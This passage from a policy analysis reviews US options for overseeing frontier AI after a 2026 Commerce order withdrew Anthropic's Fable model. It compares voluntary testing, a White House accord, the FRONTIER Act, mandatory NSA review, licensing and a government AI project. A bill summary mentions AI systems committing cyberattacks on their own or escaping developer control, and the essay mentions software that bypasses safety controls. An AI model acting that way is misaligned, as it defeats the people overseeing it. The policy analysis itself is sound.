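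Kessler had meanwhile told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which it might use against a company that ignored the voluntary process. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were treating the June testing order as mandatory.

The White House finished its framework in August but didn't publish it, so it did little to clear this up. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for its release in September, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to the big companies. Businesses were eager to become trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that outsiders didn't know how the administration chose these partners.

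On 4 December the newsletter Transformer described the administration's practice as, in effect, approval. No public statement from the White House or the Commerce Department confirms this. The June order disclaims any licensing power, and Altman's remark that the review of GPT-6 Astra was "productive" doesn't show whether OpenAI could have released the model without the review.

Transformer's description is still plausible, because a company that expects an export order if it refuses a request will treat the request as a command. The clearest evidence against it would be a developer releasing a frontier model against official advice without being penalized. No such case is public, but that could also be because officials have never objected to a release.

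### Would a procedure have helped?

In R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026), Adam Thierer says Washington has reached "the worst of all worlds". He complains that governance is arbitrary and improvised, and that Congress has provided no guidance in law. The second complaint is close to the diagnosis of Rasser, who blames the lack of a trusted, standard way to check a security claim and choose a proportionate remedy. Rasser thinks the government needed such a process even if it was right about Fable. People who distrust regulation can instead take the events of June as proof that intervention itself does harm.

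Some of the harm in June looks avoidable. Fable became unavailable worldwide because the order covered every foreigner and took effect immediately. An official with a prepared procedure could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, or restricted only the hacking abilities. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train and test the new classifier.

Other problems would have remained. Any procedure that required the same fix would have caused the same extra refusals for programmers. Foreign customers might distrust an orderly ban as much as a sudden one, though published rules would let them judge the risk in advance.

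Rasser's diagnosis also needs qualifying, because the government had helped test Fable before its release. Officials had no agreed way to judge a problem found after release, and more testing beforehand wouldn't have given them one.

The episode shows that a Commerce Secretary can take an American model off the world market in one evening, even under an administration that has disclaimed mandatory licensing. But one episode isn't enough to tell how often officials would do this or how much harm federal involvement does on average. Estimates of the capability gap can't settle the matter either, because they are too rough to show the effect of an 18-day interruption.

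The Pentagon case gives the stronger reason to doubt that a procedure would be enough. The law already required officials to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before designating it, but they did not. Lin held that such errors mattered, while the appeals court called them harmless. A new procedure for AI models would need courts willing to enforce it quickly. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the designation. If a ruling on a banned model took that long, Chinese developers would have nearly caught up with the model by the time its owner could sell it again.

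## What forms could a federal role take?

In June the Commerce Department used export rules to take Fable off the market. Congress had passed no law setting out when officials may withdraw an AI model, what they must prove, or how soon a court must hear the developer. Proposals for a federal role range from audits that companies arrange themselves to a government takeover of the industry. They differ most in who can stop a release and in what happens when officials are slow.

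### Voluntary tests and a one-page accord

The lightest form is voluntary testing, which already exists in the June order and in CAISI's agreements with developers. It takes little time if the tests overlap with a company's own. But a company can refuse them, and one that fears an export order may agree to whatever the government asks.

Some proposals would strengthen this form without making it compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates a blueprint that one developer published the day after the June order. The blueprint would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and have it measure how far AI systems are improving themselves. AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) summarises a bill that would require the NSA to write a playbook on the weaknesses of AI technologies.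 A playbook would cost little and be hard to abuse, but it would be less useful to a developer than a specific warning.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made broader promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor is to check it again, and a committee of the company's board is to oversee all of this work. The accord is voluntary. President Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023.

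Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority. But one of its leaders also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate the companies, so they may take the force's requests more seriously than they otherwise would.

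When the force met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

Deciding what an auditor should check is harder than hiring one. Under the accord, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so a pass at Meta may not mean the same thing as a pass at Google.

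The accord does little about theft, because none of its four layers mentions guarding the weights. It might do more about racing, because companies find restraint easier when they can see what their rivals are doing, and the signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals have nothing to check. The meetings also carry a legal risk, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

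### Private verifiers with a public licence

Dean Ball wants private organisations to check companies' safety claims under government supervision. Under his 2025 proposal, participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. He prefers several such bodies to one agency because they can specialise and because a developer treated unfairly by one can go to another.

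That freedom to switch is also the main weakness. Suppose a model's safeguards are inadequate, and each verifier has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. A developer that could consult five verifiers and publish only the best result would have a 67 percent chance of getting a pass, even if all five were honest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

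The most detailed attempt to deal with this problem is a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on richer developers.

Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the day of release. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had done so. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. The accord's auditors are asked only to do something like the yearly audit.

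The bill makes it harder to shop for a lenient verifier. Verifiers send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a company can't hide a bad one. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But a developer can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency, and the department would have to notice the leniency before it could act.

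The verifiers would also have to apply a very difficult standard. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. A model worth $50 billion to society that might cause a $1 trillion disaster would pass if the chance of disaster were 1 percent, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fail if the chance were 10 percent. Nobody can yet measure such chances well enough to tell those two cases apart, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

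The FRONTIER Act does more about theft than the accord does. A company's safety plan would have to explain how it secures its unpublished weights, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. In the earlier invented example, a company declined a $200 million security measure that would have saved it only $100 million. A fine of that size would change its mind if the rules required the measure. A company would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. This would make it harder to hide a known theft, but it wouldn't address thefts that the company never notices.

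The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally. The accord is vague about these models, and a review just before release would mostly miss them. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months.

All this would hardly delay a release, because the company would be supervised continuously and wouldn't need approval for each new model. The main costs would be staff and fees. But the bill would be slow to take effect. The department would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first verifier to hire one. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, the first compulsory assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028.

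The compute threshold could become a problem before then. The department can raise it but not lower it, while developers keep finding ways to train good models with less compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, training DeepSeek-R1 took about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. A small developer might therefore build a model with a dangerous ability without being covered.

### A power to stop a model in an emergency

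The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model's help with a weapon, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime by itself, or a system escaping its developer's control.

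Anthropic would have been much better protected under this procedure than it was in June. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that a developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

Anthropic's main argument about Fable, that other models could write the same attack code, might still have failed under the bill. The bill excuses a model for giving out information that people can easily get elsewhere, but other general-purpose models don't count as "elsewhere".

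According to the summary, the procedure is the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The words "on these grounds" may leave a gap, because a future Secretary could describe the same worry as an export problem, as Howard Lutnick did in June, and avoid the hearing. To close the gap, Congress would have to say whether access to a model counts as an export.

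Congressman Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act takes a similar approach. Companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after certain catastrophes. Such an order would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Mandatory review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a government review before each release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological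 weapons.

The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could release the model anyway.

That exception matters most when officials have too much work. Suppose companies submit three models a month and the NSA can review two. With no deadline, 12 models would be waiting after a year, and the newest would wait six months. A 60-day limit would cap the wait, but after about four months one model in three would come out without a finished review. The deadline would spare companies the delays caused by understaffing but expose the public to models that hadn't been fully reviewed. It would also let an administration that dislikes reviews easily avoid them by leaving the office short of staff.

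The longest wait would be 60 days, twice the 30 days in the June order. The bill also requires a new review after any substantial modification, so a company that frequently updates its model would face more waits. How many would depend largely on how the Commerce Department defined "substantial".

Compulsory review addresses the temptation to skip testing, because no company can gain time by refusing. The NSA is a risky choice of reviewer if its recommendations are secret, because a developer would struggle to challenge them and the public couldn't tell a security fix from a political demand. A right to appeal to a judge with a security clearance would reduce the risk.

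Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, would put NIST in charge of testing instead. His SAFE AI Act is part of a framework he released in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, and would ban software meant to bypass their safety controls. The ban would need an exception for testers, because the people who find weaknesses in safeguards, at UK AISI and elsewhere, use this kind of software.

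### The forms compared

The licensing column describes the general idea, since proposals differ in detail.

| | June order and August framework | White House accord | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | Several federal agencies | The company and an auditor it hires | The company, a yearly auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | NSA | A federal agency |
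| **What they test** | Hacking and other national-security risks | Whether the company's controls work | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Whatever the law lists |
| **Who can block release** | Nobody, formally | Nobody outside the company | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | NSA, until the developer carries out its recommendations | The agency |
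| **Time limit** | Up to 30 days | None | No wait before release | 30 days, plus 30 | Only if the law sets one |
| **Security duties for weights** | Secure environment during review | None | A security plan that meets federal minimums; report thefts in 72 hours | MeriTalk mentions none | Could be a condition of the licence |
| **Open-weight models** | Outside the framework | No special rule | Publishing weights calls for a new risk assessment | No exemption reported | Need approval before publication |
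| **State laws** | No effect | No effect | July text blocks new state duties; November summary lets stricter laws survive | No effect reported | Depends on the law |

These forms of federal involvement deal with model theft, ignorance of what models can do, and racing. The bottlenecks in electricity and visas that Buchanan and Collins describe need other laws.

### A licence for every frontier model

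Under licensing, silence from the government means no. A developer with an unanswered application can't release its model, however long it has waited.

In December 2024, several senators proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). The office would have evaluated models for national-security risks, and the bill would have prohibited developers from deploying risky ones. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

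Ball objects that no single agency could deal with such varied risks. A model can help a chemist, write legal advice and break into a computer, and an office that understood all of these would need experts from most of the government. The best reply is to limit licensing to a few dangers. An agency that judged only hacking and weapons risks would still have a hard job, but a much smaller one, and it could borrow specialists from the NSA and the Energy Department. The 2024 bill was limited to national-security risks.

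His other objection, that nobody should hold so much power, is harder to answer. Published criteria, deadlines and quick appeals would make a licence harder to abuse, but they would also make licensing more like Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. The argument for going further is that some releases can't be undone. If a model with published weights could help an amateur make a pandemic virus, releasing it because an office missed a deadline would be a terrible mistake.

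Licensing can also protect the public less than people expect. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but it delegated much of that work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and killed 346 people. An AI agency that relied on the companies for its expertise could make the same mistake, and the public would trust the models more because they had a licence.

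Stern's figures imply a wait of 28 months for a new type of medical device, which is more than four times the American lead over China. An AI licence would probably take much less time because it wouldn't depend on years of patient data, but each new frontier model is in some sense the first of its type.

Some members of Congress would go beyond licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and forbid the release of superintelligence. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, which developers say their best models already have. If China didn't pause too, the United States would probably lose its lead, though someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may accept that.

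### A Manhattan Project for AI

In the most extensive role, the federal government would build frontier AI itself, as it built the atomic bomb, or take over the companies that build it now. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something like this to happen once the government understands what is at stake. He doubts that a start-up can protect superintelligence from foreign spies or should be in charge of it.

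A single project would in principle deal with every market failure. The government has to deal with the harm a theft does to the country, so it has a reason to pay for enough security. It already has the classified warnings, and American companies would no longer race one another. The race with China would continue, and might become more dangerous if Beijing came to see American AI as a military programme rather than a commercial industry. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that such a project could provoke China into sabotage.

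Ball expects nationalisation to drive away talent and capital. Government control did not stop the Manhattan Project from attracting some of the best physicists in the world, many of them refugees from Europe, but they joined during a war against Hitler and had few other places to do the work. An AI researcher in 2026 could move to a company abroad, and a foreign researcher might not get the clearance to stay.

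The government would find it difficult to replace private capital. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or the cost of the Manhattan Project about every three weeks. Washington could afford to match them if it gave AI wartime priority, since $650 billion is well over half of what it spends on defence each year. But Congress would have to approve the money every year, and the government would lose much of the revenue that now pays for AI unless it also sold chatbots.

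The atomic precedent is not very reassuring about secrets either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly in 1946, but let private companies own reactors from 1954 to speed the development of civilian uses.

Government ownership also removes the outside check that testing is supposed to provide. A president who controlled the best models would be the developer, the tester and the main customer. In the dispute over Claude's military use, a private company could refuse a demand and take the government to court, whereas the head of a federal laboratory who refused could be fired.

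Smaller versions avoid some of this. The government could run a laboratory for classified uses alongside the private ones, or pay companies to build unusually secure data centres. It could also buy a stake in a company, as it did with Intel, which would give it influence but not necessarily make the company's models safer or harder to steal.

### What can become law?

As of early December 2026, none of the bills has reached a vote. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and the American AI Security Act are in committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

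Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Trump has threatened to veto the new Congress's bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. In September, though, Trump signed an accord stating that it may make sense "over time" to turn its promises into law.

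State laws are the hardest issue to negotiate. Companies would gain most from a federal law that replaced the states' rules, and Trump has already told the Justice Department to challenge those rules in court. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised that clause and the bill's lack of a whistleblower channel.

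Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, and that its full text had not been published by 29 November. The change should please Democrats, but it removes much of what the industry and the president wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government $600 billion better off by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

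A time limit on blocking state AI laws might be a compromise. At a debate on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to the proposal's three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, and catastrophic risks to Washington. That division would suit frontier models quite well, since the harm from a stolen model or a cyberattack can cross state lines.

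Federal help with electricity supply may pass more easily than rules for AI models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from data centres' electricity costs. The vote was procedural, however, and amendments could reduce support for the bill. In the midterms, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, and faster federal permits may not overcome those restrictions.

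If Congress passes no legislation, the Commerce Department keeps the powers it claimed in June. The FRONTIER Act would provide for hearings and court review, which the companies affected by the events of June have reason to want. A president who wants to use the powers without those checks might veto the bill.
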